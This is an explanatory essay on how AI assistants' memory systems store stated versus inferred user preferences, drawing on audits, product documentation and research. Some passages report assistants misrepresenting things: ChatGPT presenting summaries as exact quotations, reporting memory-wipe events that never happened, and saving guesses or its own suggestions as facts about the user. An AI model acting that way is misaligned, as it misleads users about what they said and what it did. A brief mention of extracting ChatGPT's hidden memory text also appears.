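# Keeping stated and inferred preferences apart in AI assistants' memory

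## How an assistant remembers a user, and what it guesses

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can carry information about a user from one conversation into the next, a feature developers call memory. The large language models that write the assistants' replies work from the text they are given, and without memory that text includes nothing from earlier conversations. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions being vegetarian and avoiding dairy, then asks in a later session what to have for dinner. An assistant without memory may well suggest chicken.

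A memory entry is an item that an assistant stores about a user and can use in later conversations. Many entries concern preferences, which here include wants, limits and instructions. A stated preference is one the user expressed in words, and it still counts as stated if it is faithfully paraphrased. An inferred preference is one the user never expressed but the assistant concluded from remarks, choices or background knowledge. Both kinds tend to be stored as short sentences about "the user", which makes them hard to tell apart later.

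### Extraction, consolidation and retrieval

*Route to Remember* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic loop that most deployed systems share. A model extracts key points from the dialogue as plain sentences and writes them to storage outside the model. When a new message arrives, the system retrieves the relevant sentences and inserts them into the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers.

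Mem0, a memory system built by Chhikara and colleagues, shows in detail how memories are written. A language model extracts candidate facts from the latest pair of messages, usually one from the user and one from the assistant. It also receives a summary of the whole conversation and, in the reported tests, the ten messages before the pair. For each candidate, the system finds the ten stored entries closest to it in meaning. A model compares them with the candidate and picks one of four operations: add a new entry, extend an existing one, delete one that the new fact contradicts, or leave the store unchanged. That choice depends on how the model interprets the sentences rather than on a fixed rule, and the assistant's own words are part of what it reads.

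In consolidation, a model rewrites conversations or older entries into shorter, lasting ones. Mem0 does this message by message. Claude's earlier memory design did it in bulk. The system condensed a user's chat history into a summary, rebuilt it every 24 hours and supplied it to each new standalone conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The current design saves separate topics during the chat. In both designs, a condensed version stands in for what the user wrote.

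Retrieval narrows things further. A store may hold hundreds of entries, and the prompt gets a few of them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, write the whole sequence as

H → M → M̃ → â

where H is the history of the interaction, M the memory written from it, M̃ the part of that memory retrieved for the present request, and â the action the assistant takes. The notation is useful because it shows how little of H reaches the end. Unless the system goes back to the old conversations, the answering model sees only M̃ and the current chat, so a detail lost at the first arrow is lost for good.

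All of this is stored as text, and the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, don't change. In Claude, the entries are kept in a list of short files that the user can read, edit or delete. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who corrects a company's old name in one file, which corrects it for every later conversation. Some researchers have tried alternatives to text. Fang and colleagues trained a small add-on to the weights for each user, so that the model could answer questions about that user with no notes in the prompt. On questions about eight users from HaluMem, a benchmark for long-term memory, their model got 59.9% right, against 47.8% for a system that retrieves text. But it also lost older facts as new ones came in, and it made up answers about things the user had never mentioned.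 In *Dynamic LSTM-based Memory Encoder For Long-term LLM Interactions*, Lou and Li (2025) compressed preferences into a list of numbers instead of sentences, and that part of their system performed poorly.

The user rarely decides what an assistant saves to memory. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories of people who had donated their data for research. They searched the messages behind the entries for phrases such as "remember" or "note that", and found an explicit request behind only 4% of them. ChatGPT had saved the rest without one. The search would have missed requests worded differently, so the true share may be somewhat higher, but it would have to have missed a great many for explicit requests to be common.

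### Two steps from message to guess

Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT to help edit a note asking her manager for sick leave. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to distinguish two steps that are often both called "memory".

The first step takes facts from the user's messages. She has asked for help with a sick-leave note, she woke up with a fever again, and she can send the client handoff tonight. These are observations, which record what the user said or did. The second step draws conclusions that she didn't write. She may have an ongoing health problem, and she may feel under pressure to work while sick. The system gives the second conclusion a confidence of 78%.

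Where does the extra content come from? Monteiro and colleagues answer in terms of information theory. The mutual information between the message and the inferred attribute is low, meaning that the message on its own reveals little about it. The model fills the gap with what it has learned about workplaces, about illness and about how people write to their managers. It follows that a conclusion of this kind leans heavily on what is typical of people who send such messages, and it can be wrong about the person who sent this one. (The example comes from a research tool that the authors built for a study of how users react to such inferences. They are careful to say that a commercial assistant might not form the same ones.)

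They took the distinction from Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), whose *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* presents a system that watches a person's screen and writes statements about that person, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. In that system, observations are "factual records, not inferences". The system may derive from a wedding invitation on the screen that the user is invited to a friend's wedding, with confidence 1.0, and needs to buy or rent a suit, with confidence 0.4. A single observation can support several conclusions, as here, and each conclusion can also rest on other observations.

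The two systems differ in what counts as an observation, which matters for memory. For Shaikh and colleagues, it is the raw input, such as a screenshot. For Monteiro and colleagues, it is a sentence that a model has already written about a message, and a model can misread a message. One of their participants had pasted in a job description for a role they were applying for, and the system took a detail in it to be true of the participant. "The user pasted a job description" would have been a sound observation. When the record keeps the content but not the fact that the user pasted it, the error is already there before the second step begins.

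### Grades between statement and guess

Real entries can't always be sorted cleanly into statements and guesses. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how well the user's own history supported each ChatGPT entry, on a five-point scale. The examples below are theirs, mostly paraphrased.

| Grade | What the user wrote | What ChatGPT stored |
|---|---|---|
| Directly stated | Had already removed the senate's power to dissolve the house in a model | The same fact, in the third person |
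| Paraphrased or summarised | Asked for help with questions to put to an employer at a job interview | The user is preparing for a job interview |
| Logically inferred | Asked for cheap meals that give more energy through the day | The user wants to improve energy levels by adjusting diet |
| Weakly supported | "Give me bands like Nirvana" | "User likes Nirvana" |
| Unsupported or contradicted | Asked for a cover letter and attached a file | The user's name |

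The judge put 77% of entries in the top two grades, 14% in the middle one, 5% under weak support and 4% under no support. Two authors rated a sample of 50 entries and agreed with the judge about 94% of the time. By this measure, most of what ChatGPT stored was close to what people had told it, and roughly a quarter went beyond that.

The share of unsupported entries is probably too high, because the judge had no access to uploaded files. The name in the last row, for example, may have been correct. But the history used to check each entry included earlier memory entries, which could make the share too low. A guess that ChatGPT stored in March could count as support for a similar one in April. The effect on the average looks small, since the mean rating was 4.11 when the judge was given only the current conversation and 4.25 when it was given the full history. It could still determine whether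 a particular entry counts as supported.

It can also be hard to tell whether a user has stated a preference, because some replies are clear only alongside the question that prompted them. Lou and Li trained a classifier to spot messages that express a preference. It did well on sentences with words like "prefer" or "love". But when the assistant in one test dialogue asked whether the user liked Liverpool and the user replied "helll nahhh", the classifier detected no preference.

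A subtler kind of guess is to record something the user said once as a lasting trait. *Remembered as Brief*, a study of how stored preferences affect later answers, includes an experiment in which five models wrote memory notes after an ordinary chat, such as one about organising a garage or planning a dinner menu. In one version, the user made a passing remark to do with anxiety, numbers or forms. Three of the models mentioned it in every note they wrote, a fourth in 99% and the fifth in 78%, compared with at most 5% when the chat contained no such remark. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) concludes that turning a passing remark into a stored trait is universal among these models, but the experiment counted mentions, and a note can mention a remark without turning it into a trait. When a note does, the result can be misleading. "The user is anxious about numbers" can be a fair paraphrase of what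 someone said one evening but a poor description of the person. A participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues objected when the system turned a single request into an ongoing habit. The scale that Dash and colleagues used measures how far an entry departs from the user's words, but not how far it stretches those words over time, so an entry can score well and still present a passing remark as a lasting trait.

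### Entries that did not begin with the user

Memory entries can also start from something the assistant proposes, rather than something the user wrote or did. Chen and colleagues describe an assistant that proposes to decline all future cold sales pitches without consulting the user. The memory system may store the same standing instruction whether the user agrees or moves on to something else. They tested two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, with their built-in memory systems. Of the ignored proposals that the agents kept, they recorded between 86% and 100% as confirmed information or as facts about the user.

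Such proposals are common. In WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, Chen and colleagues found that users did not take up 24.3% of the assistant's proposals and accepted another 41.3% only implicitly. Implicit acceptance is the harder case because someone who goes along with a suggestion has accepted it for now, but may have had no view on the subject until the assistant raised it.

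Other entries come from third parties, through web pages, emails or documents that somebody else wrote. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Memory Becomes Authority* that an entry such as "The user lives in Seattle" reads the same whether the user said it or a third party reported it and the user never confirmed it. Consolidation can also promote a claim beyond its source, they write, for example by turning an outside suggestion into a user preference or a tool's output into a user's intention. If a calendar shows that Thursday afternoon is free, it does not follow that the user wants to book anything then. These mistakes can happen even when nothing in the entry is false. They also become more likely as assistants read more widely. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory can draw on files and on connected apps such as Gmail, where much of the text is by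 other people.

### The traveller's three entries

Consider a traveller who plans trips with an assistant. The traveller once wrote "I don't eat meat", has booked a quiet restaurant three times, and on the last trip accepted the assistant's suggestion of a hotel outside the centre. A careless memory stores three lines:

- The user prefers vegetarian food.
- The user prefers quiet restaurants.
- The user prefers hotels outside the centre.

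The first line comes from something the traveller said, though "prefers" records a limit as a preference. The second is a guess from three observations, and the bookings might have had another explanation, such as a colleague who is hard of hearing. The third began as the assistant's own suggestion, which the traveller accepted once, perhaps because the room was cheap. When the traveller next asks for a weekend in an unfamiliar city, all three may appear in the model's prompt in the same form, with the same verb. Nothing in the entries shows which one the traveller actually said, so the model has little basis for deciding which should shape its answer, or how firmly.

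## What deployed assistants store and how they label it

OpenAI has rebuilt ChatGPT's memory twice since 2024. The versions differ in how much they record about where an entry came from (its provenance) and in who can see that record. The user may look up an entry in settings, and the model receives it in the prompt.

### Saved memories, 2024

The first design was a plain list. In February 2024 OpenAI began letting a small group of users ask ChatGPT to remember something or "let it pick up details itself" (*Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, 2024). In one of OpenAI's examples, a parent mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a birthday card with a jellyfish in a party hat. Users could read the list in settings and delete items, but they couldn't look up where an item came from, because memories "aren't linked to specific conversations". From September 2024 a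 notice did tell them when ChatGPT had saved something, while they could still remember what they had typed.

The model read the same entries with a date attached. The security researcher Johann Rehberger got ChatGPT to print the text it receives ahead of a user's message. His blog post *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (Embrace The Red, 2025) reproduces a line dated May 2, 2025: "The user likes ice cream and cookies." The date shows when ChatGPT wrote the entry, but not whether the user asked ChatGPT to save it, mentioned ice cream in passing, or only wanted a cookie recipe.

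Hayes (2025), an engineer, describes small tests in *How ChatGPT Memory Works* that involved typing short self-descriptions into ChatGPT and checking its list of saved memories. "I'm a climber" left no entry, while "Remember that I'm a climber" produced "Is a climber". "I'm a software engineer" produced "Is a software engineer" without any request. The two entries have the same format, so they don't show that Hayes asked for only one of them. Hayes had stated both facts, but a guess by the model would fit the same format. Hayes also quotes the instructions for the tool that writes the entries. They prohibit saving sensitive information or short-term interests, but include nothing about marking whether the user stated something or the model inferred it.

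OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* defines saved memories as "details you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". OpenAI's main help page now also includes details that ChatGPT saves as useful context. A user who has seen only the narrower definition would assume they had asked ChatGPT to save everything on the list, including any details it added on its own.

### What donated accounts contained

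For most entries that would be wrong, since Dash and colleagues found an explicit request behind only 4% of the 2,050 saved memories they audited. The data came from 80 people who had obtained their ChatGPT data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated it. Of these donors, 65 had at least one memory, and 25 had asked for at least one update. The conversations in which ChatGPT wrote these entries contain 22,971 user messages, or about one entry for every eleven messages.

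The count of requests comes from a keyword search, which could have overcounted or undercounted them. The search terms included "save" and "store", so a message about saving money could count as a request. The terms the paper lists are also all English, but 30 of the 65 people with memories wrote mainly in other languages. If the search missed their requests, the true share of requested entries could be well above 4%. Even if the share were double that, ChatGPT would have created more than nine in ten entries without a request.

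Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, found a similar pattern in a larger sample of 12,112 memories from 766 users, with signs of an explicit request in 0.6% of them. Garimella calls the analysis a first pass and describes GPT-5 labelling the memories themselves. If GPT-5 didn't also see the messages that led to them, it would have missed many requests, since a memory such as "Is a climber" doesn't show whether the user asked ChatGPT to save it. I would therefore trust the 4% more, although the larger sample makes it harder to dismiss the pattern as peculiar to 80 people.

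An entry that the user didn't ask to save can still accurately record what they said. Most did, since GPT-4o, the audit's judge, rated 77% of all entries as stated or paraphrased. One of the few it rated as weakly supported was "User likes Nirvana"; the user had only asked for similar bands, which could have been for a friend. Another came from a user who asked ChatGPT to change someone's occupation to "something more interesting", apparently in a piece of fiction. The resulting memory recorded a new job as creative director of a sustainable fashion brand, which the user's request didn't mention.

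Dash and colleagues also describe 84% of the memories as directly grounded in what users wrote, but the figure is the average share of an entry's words that also occur in the text used for comparison. That share was 47% when the text was only the message that triggered the entry, 63% when it included the user's earlier messages from the same conversation, and 84% when it was the full history, which included older memories. A longer text contains more words, so the overlap rises whether or not the text supports the entry. For example, the entry "User likes Nirvana" shares its most important word with the message "I can't stand Nirvana", which contradicts it.

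The judge's ratings are a better guide, but they too depended on context. The mean rating was 3.4 out of 5 when the judge had only the triggering message and 4.11 when it had the conversation. Many entries evidently draw on several messages, so a link to the last one would often not be enough to check them.

About 38% of the entries ChatGPT saved recorded a desire, a category that covers preferences, wishes and goals. These were 73% of the entries that described a mental state, which made up 52% of the total. About 7% of all entries contained data that the GDPR treats as especially sensitive, most often about health, although OpenAI had said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless users asked it to.

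The audit by Dash and colleagues, published in February 2026, covers only saved memories. By then, ChatGPT had also been building a profile of each user from past chats for months, and that profile probably contains more inferences than the saved memories do.

### The profile users couldn't open, 2025

OpenAI introduced the profile in April 2025 under the name "chat history". Users could switch it off, but there was no page where they could read it. Some retrieved the text by asking ChatGPT to repeat it.

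Rehberger's copy has a section called "Assistant Response Preferences", which opens with "These notes reflect assumed user preferences based on past conversations." Fifteen notes follow. The first gives a conclusion, that the user prefers structured formatting, and then the evidence, that the user explicitly asked for such formats in multiple interactions. It ends with the tag "Confidence=high". Other sections hold highlights of past conversations and facts about the user, with the same tag.

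This gave the model far more information than the saved list did. The heading marked the notes as assumptions, and a note could include the observation behind it. The confidence tag added less. Embrace The Red reports that it "so far was always set to high", so the user's name and a judgement about the user's analytical style had the same rating. Hayes found one "medium", on an interest in trading the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and suggested that the level might reflect how many similar messages the system had grouped together, which would make it a measure of repetition rather than accuracy.

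The programmer Simon Willison published another copy. In the full text, posted as simonw (2025), the entry on where Willison lives includes the note "Explicitly referenced multiple times". Another entry describes the user as enjoying "gamified approaches to problem-solving", based on requests such as one to act as a raccoon planning a covert whale rescue. Both entries open with a claim made without qualification, so a reader has to read past the first sentence to see that the first entry is a statement and the second a guess. The dates also help, because they show that all the dated entries under "Helpful User Insights" describe conversations from October 2024 or earlier, more than six months before Willison extracted them.

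These copies may contain errors, because ChatGPT produced them itself and it makes mistakes when it repeats its instructions. Rehberger saw it move notes from one section to another and report three "memory-wipe events" that had never happened. Willison's copy has no confidence tags, perhaps because ChatGPT dropped them while converting the text to another format. But Rehberger and Willison found the same section headings in separate accounts, and Hayes found notes of the same form. The evidence is therefore good for the general layout but weaker for the exact wording of any one note.

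Rehberger also found a section with about 40 recent chats, each with a time and the messages the user had typed. This section had the best provenance in the design because it kept the user's own words. But it left out ChatGPT's replies, so a message like "yes, do that" would appear without the suggestion the user was accepting.

Users couldn't see any of this, so it didn't help them. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, describes asking for a picture of a dog in a pelican costume and getting one with a "Half Moon Bay" sign in the background. ChatGPT explained that Willison had mentioned being there before. The memory was correct and Willison had stated it, but Willison objected to the lack of control. Willison could browse the old list and delete unhelpful notes, while the new profile shaped answers out of sight.

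### Dreaming and the memory summary, 2026

OpenAI calls the process behind the profile "dreaming". A background system reads across many conversations and rewrites what ChatGPT stores about the user. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2025 version could only supplement saved memories. The version launched in June 2026 can work without them, and it includes a memory summary page where users can read and correct a prose overview.

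Users can now view a summary of the profile, but not the version the model uses. OpenAI describes this summary as a high-level view that may omit details, including some from sources that it doesn't display individually. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor its help page mentions a label that distinguishes what the user said from what ChatGPT inferred.

One of OpenAI's demonstrations shows why that matters. A user asks for help with a trip to Singapore, and OpenAI explains that earlier travel planning gave ChatGPT this person's preferences for wildlife photography, strong air conditioning and quiet dinners over crowded bars. ChatGPT's answer refers to "your known constraints" and steers the user away from hawker centres, the open-air food halls that are a famous part of the city's food, on the first night "because you dislike cramped solo seating". The user may have once written exactly that,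 or ChatGPT may have inferred it from the preference for quiet dinners, and the answer doesn't show which.

Dreaming can also turn a statement into a guess. In OpenAI's example, the memory "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the planned date has passed. The user stated the plan, but Dreaming inferred from the calendar that the trip took place. If the user cancelled without telling ChatGPT, the new memory is false. "You planned to go to Singapore in July 2026" would be just as current and would still be true.

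ChatGPT's Sources feature is the best tool in the current design for tracing where a remembered detail came from. Below an answer, it may list the past chat, saved memory, file or email that contributed to it, which the user can open and check. It helps only after a memory has affected an answer, and OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor.

OpenAI tested all three designs, and The Decoder reported the scores. Recall of facts about the user rose from 41.5% with the 2024 design to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. The freshness score, which measures whether ChatGPT answers correctly when the passage of time matters, rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%.

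These are large gains, but the tests don't measure whether the guesses are accurate. In the recall test, as OpenAI describes it, each prompt requires a fact about the user, and the model earns credit for using that fact correctly. A system could store many wrong guesses without losing credit, unless one of them made an answer worse. OpenAI doesn't describe any prompts where the model should leave a memory unused. It also defines preferences broadly, to include instructions, personal constraints such as being vegetarian, and "implicit preferences", such as wanting local suggestions because one lives near San Francisco. A single score for all of these can't show whether ChatGPT respects stated preferences more reliably than inferred ones.

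Some users preferred saved memories to the summary. Deltarune argued in the OpenAI forum post *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* that a text that "summarizes and infers" can't preserve exact details, exceptions and priorities as reliably as entries the user saved on purpose. Others in the thread agreed. One had used saved memories to store working rules, such as when the assistant should ask a clarifying question, and could no longer tell the model's knowledge from its inferences. Another compared the saved list to a database and the summary to a dashboard, and feared that detailed notes on stock, certification and prices would be reduced to "the user works in jewelry".

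A reply signed "Mark G." said that the summary was not meant to replace saved memories. OpenAI's help page is less reassuring, since there the company calls the old list "legacy" and has users switch between the two where the option is available. The thread comes from a handful of people with unusually elaborate set-ups, so it can't show how common the problem is. They also remember the old list as tidier than it usually was. Their own entries may well have been deliberate, but most of those in the donated accounts were not. Their point about wording still holds, because someone who saves an exact rule has stated a preference, and a system that rewrites the rule in the background may not keep it intact.

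### Claude, Gemini and Copilot

Claude's current memory resembles ChatGPT's original list more than ChatGPT's new summary. Claude saves topics on its own during a chat, and users can also tell it to "remember this". Anthropic describes one list that holds both kinds of topic, and mentions no source or date for a topic on its help page. When Claude searches past conversations, it links to the original chat, so a detail it finds that way has a source that the same detail in a topic may lack.

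When a user deleted a chat in the older design, its contribution also disappeared from the daily summary. In the new design, a topic remains after the user deletes the chat it came from, so there may be no original wording to check it against. Claude saves sensitive subjects only if the user has opted in, and it shows a notice each time, while the user can still compare the entry with what they just said.

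Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes a separate settings page where users can type what they want Gemini to remember, which they can also ask it to do in a chat. Anything they type on that page is stated rather than inferred. Learning from past chats has its own switch, which was on by default when Google introduced it in August 2025, according to 9to5Google (2025). If someone has used Gemini to plan a YouTube channel about Japanese culture, it might later suggest a video about trying a Japanese craft for the first time. That suggestion relies on an inference from past chats that the interest is lasting.

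Gemini can also draw on Gmail, Photos and other Google services, which Google lists separately from past chats and the user's instructions. Google said that answers "may indicate" when they use past chats (quoted in 9to5Google, 2025). Gemini gained its own memory summary in November 2026 (Tom's Guide, *Google Gemini’s new Memory summary shows what it remembers about you*).

In Copilot for work accounts, Microsoft distinguishes custom instructions, saved memories and details inferred from chat history. Saved memories stay until the user deletes them, whereas Copilot may update or discard details from chat history as it learns what is useful. But these categories describe how Copilot stores something, and saved memories can include both statements and guesses. Microsoft explains on its help page about managing memories that what Copilot "infers from your chats becomes memories". The same collection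 holds what users ask Copilot to save, such as a preference for Excel over PowerPoint in reports. Copilot also merges related memories, so a request and a guess on the same subject could end up as one entry.

Microsoft's pages are inconsistent about how much say users have in what Copilot saves. According to the page on managing memories, Copilot asks before saving something that seems important, but according to the page on personalisation, it saves key information automatically. Neither the management page nor the page for administrators mentions a source or date for individual memories. Copilot also keeps no audit log of memory actions, so an organisation couldn't use one to trace how an entry arose.

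The table shows where each assistant stores what users ask it to remember, where it stores what it picks up without being asked, and what source information it provides.

| Assistant | Saved on request | Picked up unasked | Source a user may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved memories | Saved list | Same list | None in the original design |
| ChatGPT, since June 2026 | Memory summary | Same summary | Items listed under some answers |
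| Claude | Topics | Topics | Link to a chat, when Claude searches past chats |
| Gemini | Saved info | Details from past chats and connected apps | Past chats, noted with some answers |
| Copilot for work | Saved memories | Saved memories and chat-history details | None described |

Gemini comes closest to separating stated from inferred preferences, because it gives users a place to write their own entries. But the separation depends on how an entry arrived, so if a user states a firm dislike in an ordinary chat without asking Gemini to remember it, Gemini may pick it up in the same way as an inferred preference.

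### Moving a memory to another assistant

Anthropic and Google both let users import memories from a rival assistant by copy and paste. The user gives the old assistant a ready-made prompt and pastes its reply into the new one, which turns the text into memories.

Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* gives the full prompt for exporting memories from another assistant, and parts of it help preserve provenance. The old assistant is told to list every entry without summaries or omissions, with the date where available and the user's words "verbatim where possible". But stored memories and anything else it has learned from past conversations go in the same list, and it isn't told to mark which items the user stated. Any date given is when the old assistant saved the entry, which may be long after the user mentioned the subject.

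An assistant asked for exact words may not give them either. When Hayes asked ChatGPT in 2025 to quote messages more than about two weeks old, it gave summaries and presented them as quotations. Newer versions may do better, but a user who no longer has the old chats can't easily check whether a quotation is exact.

Suppose the traveller from the earlier example moves from ChatGPT to Claude. ChatGPT lists hotels outside the centre among the traveller's preferences, although an assistant suggested them and the traveller accepted the suggestion once. The traveller pastes the list into Claude, which extracts what it considers key information and stores it as new entries. A system that treats everything users submit as their own word would count this as a stated preference. Anthropic's instructions describe no label for imported entries that would prevent this.

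The same problem can arise within one company. When Anthropic moved users to Claude's new memory, it advised anyone who thought Claude had forgotten something to export the old memory, which was a summary written by Claude, and paste the missing part back in.

Google asks for less detail than Anthropic does. Google's *Make the switch* has the old assistant generate "a summary of your preferences", which Gemini then analyses and saves. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, examines the mock-up that Google published with the feature in March 2026. It shows a pasted text titled "User Onboarding Memory Log" and described there as "a durable synthesis" of one person's memories. Gaertner argues that such a log holds "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". This claim is too strong for ChatGPT's saved memories, because many of the audited entries stayed close to users'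 words. It describes the 2025 profile more accurately. A pasted summary can mix what users said with what the system inferred, without showing which is which.

Google also lets people import their full chat history. This transfers more data, much of it private, but it includes the original messages, so someone could still check whether the traveller ever asked for a hotel outside the centre.

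## Whether stated and inferred preferences should be treated differently

A developer who wanted to keep the traveller's hotel out of the stated preferences would first have to choose how to store it. The developer could use a single blended profile, put statements and guesses in separate stores, or keep one store and label each entry with its source.

### Three ways to store a preference

The simplest design is a blended profile, where a model combines everything it draws on into one prose description of the user, much as in ChatGPT's memory summary. Some systems use the source of a detail, but only as one part of a score. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes one that scores each detail between 0 and 1 based on whether the user stated it or the system inferred it, whether it agrees with what the system already holds, and how precise it is. If the score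 is below 0.6, the system plans a clarifying question instead of saving the detail. This is a sensible filter, but nobody can work out the source from the score, since a vague statement and a precise guess could both score 0.7.

Hindsight, a memory system for AI agents, stores the agent's opinions separately from its facts and records each opinion with a short rationale, a confidence score and the time the agent formed it (*Hindsight is 20/20*, 2025). A developer can then retrieve the agent's facts about a subject separately from its opinions (*Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, 2026). These opinions can be about anything, but the same division would work for guesses about a user. It wouldn't guarantee that the user's statements come first, though, because Hindsight goes through its opinions and synthesised profiles before the raw facts when it reflects on a question. Hindsight scored 64.1% on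 BEAM, a test of memory over very long histories, and the next-best system scored 40.6%. Separate stores evidently needn't ruin recall, but the test compared whole systems, so the scores don't show whether the split helped.

BeliefMem, the system in *Belief Memory* (2026), comes close to the labelled design. Each entry holds a conclusion together with references to the evidence for it, information about time and a score. When new evidence supports the same conclusion, the system attaches it to the existing entry. In a labelled store, the traveller's three entries might look like this:

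- Doesn't eat meat. The user said so.
- Prefers quiet restaurants. Inferred from three bookings.
- Prefers hotels outside the centre. The assistant suggested one and the user accepted it once.

Labels have an advantage over separate stores in cases like the hotel. The traveller agreed to the hotel but never asked for it, so it fits badly in either store, whereas a label can describe what happened.

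### What a statement has that a guess lacks

When the traveller writes "I don't eat meat", the assistant can follow that limit without inferring anything. If it looks only for quiet restaurants, it is acting on a preference it inferred from three bookings, and the traveller could fairly object that they never asked for this.

People seem to care about this difference. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries about six ways of personalising an assistant. All of them had taken part two years earlier in PRISM, a study of what people want from AI. Methods that relied on users' deliberate input scored an average of 74.2 out of 100 for acceptability, while methods that inferred things about users, for instance from their chat history or psychological characteristics, scored 52.5. The deliberate methods included rating the assistant's answers as well as stating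 preferences, so the gap isn't only about stated preferences.

A wrong guess about a preference is also harder for the user to catch than a misquotation, which people can recognise because they know roughly what they said. If an assistant wrongly guesses that a traveller dislikes central hotels and leaves them off a list, the traveller sees nothing to object to, and their choices from the remaining hotels may seem to confirm the guess.

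Statements and guesses also need to be corrected differently. If the traveller starts eating fish, a new statement should replace the old one, which was true when it was made. If the guess about restaurants is wrong, only the conclusion should be removed, because the three bookings still happened. A system that deletes the conclusion without recording why may draw it again after a fourth booking. When a profile blends statements and guesses, it is hard to tell which correction applies to a given sentence.

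### What choices reveal

For much of the twentieth century, many economists would have advised an AI assistant's developer to give more weight to what users do than to what they say. In economics, a stated preference is one that someone reports, for instance in a survey about which phone they would buy, while a revealed preference is one that an observer infers from an actual choice. Paul Samuelson pioneered the theory of revealed preference in 1938, when economists could observe purchases but had no reliable way to measure the satisfaction people got from them.

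Economists also came to treat choices as a guide to people's welfare. *Debiasing or regularisation?* explains that they had to assume that people can rank all the options, that these rankings are consistent and don't shift with irrelevant details of the situation, and that choices reveal the rankings. Behavioural research has since found systematic patterns in real choices that violate these assumptions.

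Stated preferences can be unreliable too. *Nudging to donate organs* cites a study in which most consumers said they would stop buying a brand if they learned that its production involved child labour, but significantly fewer did so. Such answers may describe the person someone would like to be. *Preferences as fairness judgments* adds that ranking alternatives completely and consistently takes enormous mental effort. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* leaves open the possibility that people form some preferences only when they choose. If they do, a memory entry from March records what someone settled on at that time, whether they stated the preference or the assistant inferred it from their behaviour.

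Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products a person sees, rely on a similar distinction. Explicit feedback is a deliberate response, such as a survey answer or a click on "Show less", while implicit feedback is behaviour such as opening a post or lingering on it. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, uses the same terms for preferences that users specify directly (explicit) and those that systems infer from behaviour or context (implicit).

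These pairs of terms don't correspond exactly. Someone who gives a historical novel five stars has given explicit feedback, yet researchers often count ratings as revealed preferences. In an assistant's memory, the rating would be an observation and "likes historical fiction" an inferred preference. So when a study finds that revealed preferences predict better, it matters whether the researchers collected people's deliberate judgements or observed their ordinary behaviour.

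### Reasons to let them blend

People's choices can predict their preferences better than their own descriptions do. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) had 60 people answer 34 survey questions, many about their reading habits and tastes, and then pick the text they preferred from each of 100 pairs. Models trained on 90 of a person's choices predicted that person's other choices with 75.8% accuracy, and 15 choices were enough for about 70%. Adding the survey answers did little to improve accuracy.

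The comparison put the survey at a disadvantage. Its questions were about favourite genres and the importance of things like a gripping plot, but the texts were 150-word extracts, which leave little room for a plot. The choices were also careful judgements made for a study, and few people will give an assistant 90 of those, or even 15.

Another argument, that stated preferences are scarce, is weaker for assistants than for social media. Social media platforms collect far more clicks than survey answers, but people use assistants mostly by writing to them, and most of the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues audited stayed close to what users wrote.

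Statements can also go out of date. Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own descriptions, written two years earlier, of how they wanted an AI to behave, and 92.0% agreed that the description still reflected their preferences. Even so, 46.8% edited it when given the chance, changing about 121 characters on average, or roughly one sentence in a text of two to five. Broad preferences seem to last well, though many people will refine them if asked. The result doesn't show whether more specific or temporary preferences, such as for window seats or a diet tried in January, last as well.

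Labels also have drawbacks. A model has to assign them, they take up room in the prompt, and a wrong label could do more harm than no label by presenting a guess as something the user said. OpenAI's gains in recall show that a synthesised profile can work well, and OpenAI doesn't describe using any labels. Kirk and colleagues tested a model that blended preferences even further, turning each person's past ratings into a short string of learned numbers that nobody could read or sort into statements and guesses. Yet when participants compared first replies from four models, they chose this one 31.8% of the time, and a model with a written description of them in its prompt only 17.7% of the time. Most of that advantage didn't come from personalisation, however. Participants chose a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings 28.5% of the time, and the model with the written descriptions did worse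 largely because its replies were shorter.

The hardest objection to answer is that the boundary between stated and inferred preferences is blurred. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) compares two ways of expressing the same need. One user writes "I'm lactose intolerant and avoid dairy entirely." Another looks at a salad and three dishes containing dairy and writes that the salad "fits my dietary needs, the others don't". The second user has stated that they have a dietary need but not what it is. The memory systems that searched for matching text missed the hint and recommended a dairy dessert, so an assistant that ignored everything short of a plain statement would serve this person badly. But a vegan could have written the same sentence, so an entry that reads "avoids dairy" would be a guess, and possibly an incomplete one. Storing the remark with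 the conclusion avoids having to decide exactly which side of the boundary a preference falls on.

### When more use means less satisfaction

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) question the assumption that platforms can learn what people want from what they do. In their example, a host sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and must decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. Kleinberg et al. assume that the platform sincerely wants its users to be happy, so misreading their behaviour, rather than greed, causes the problem.

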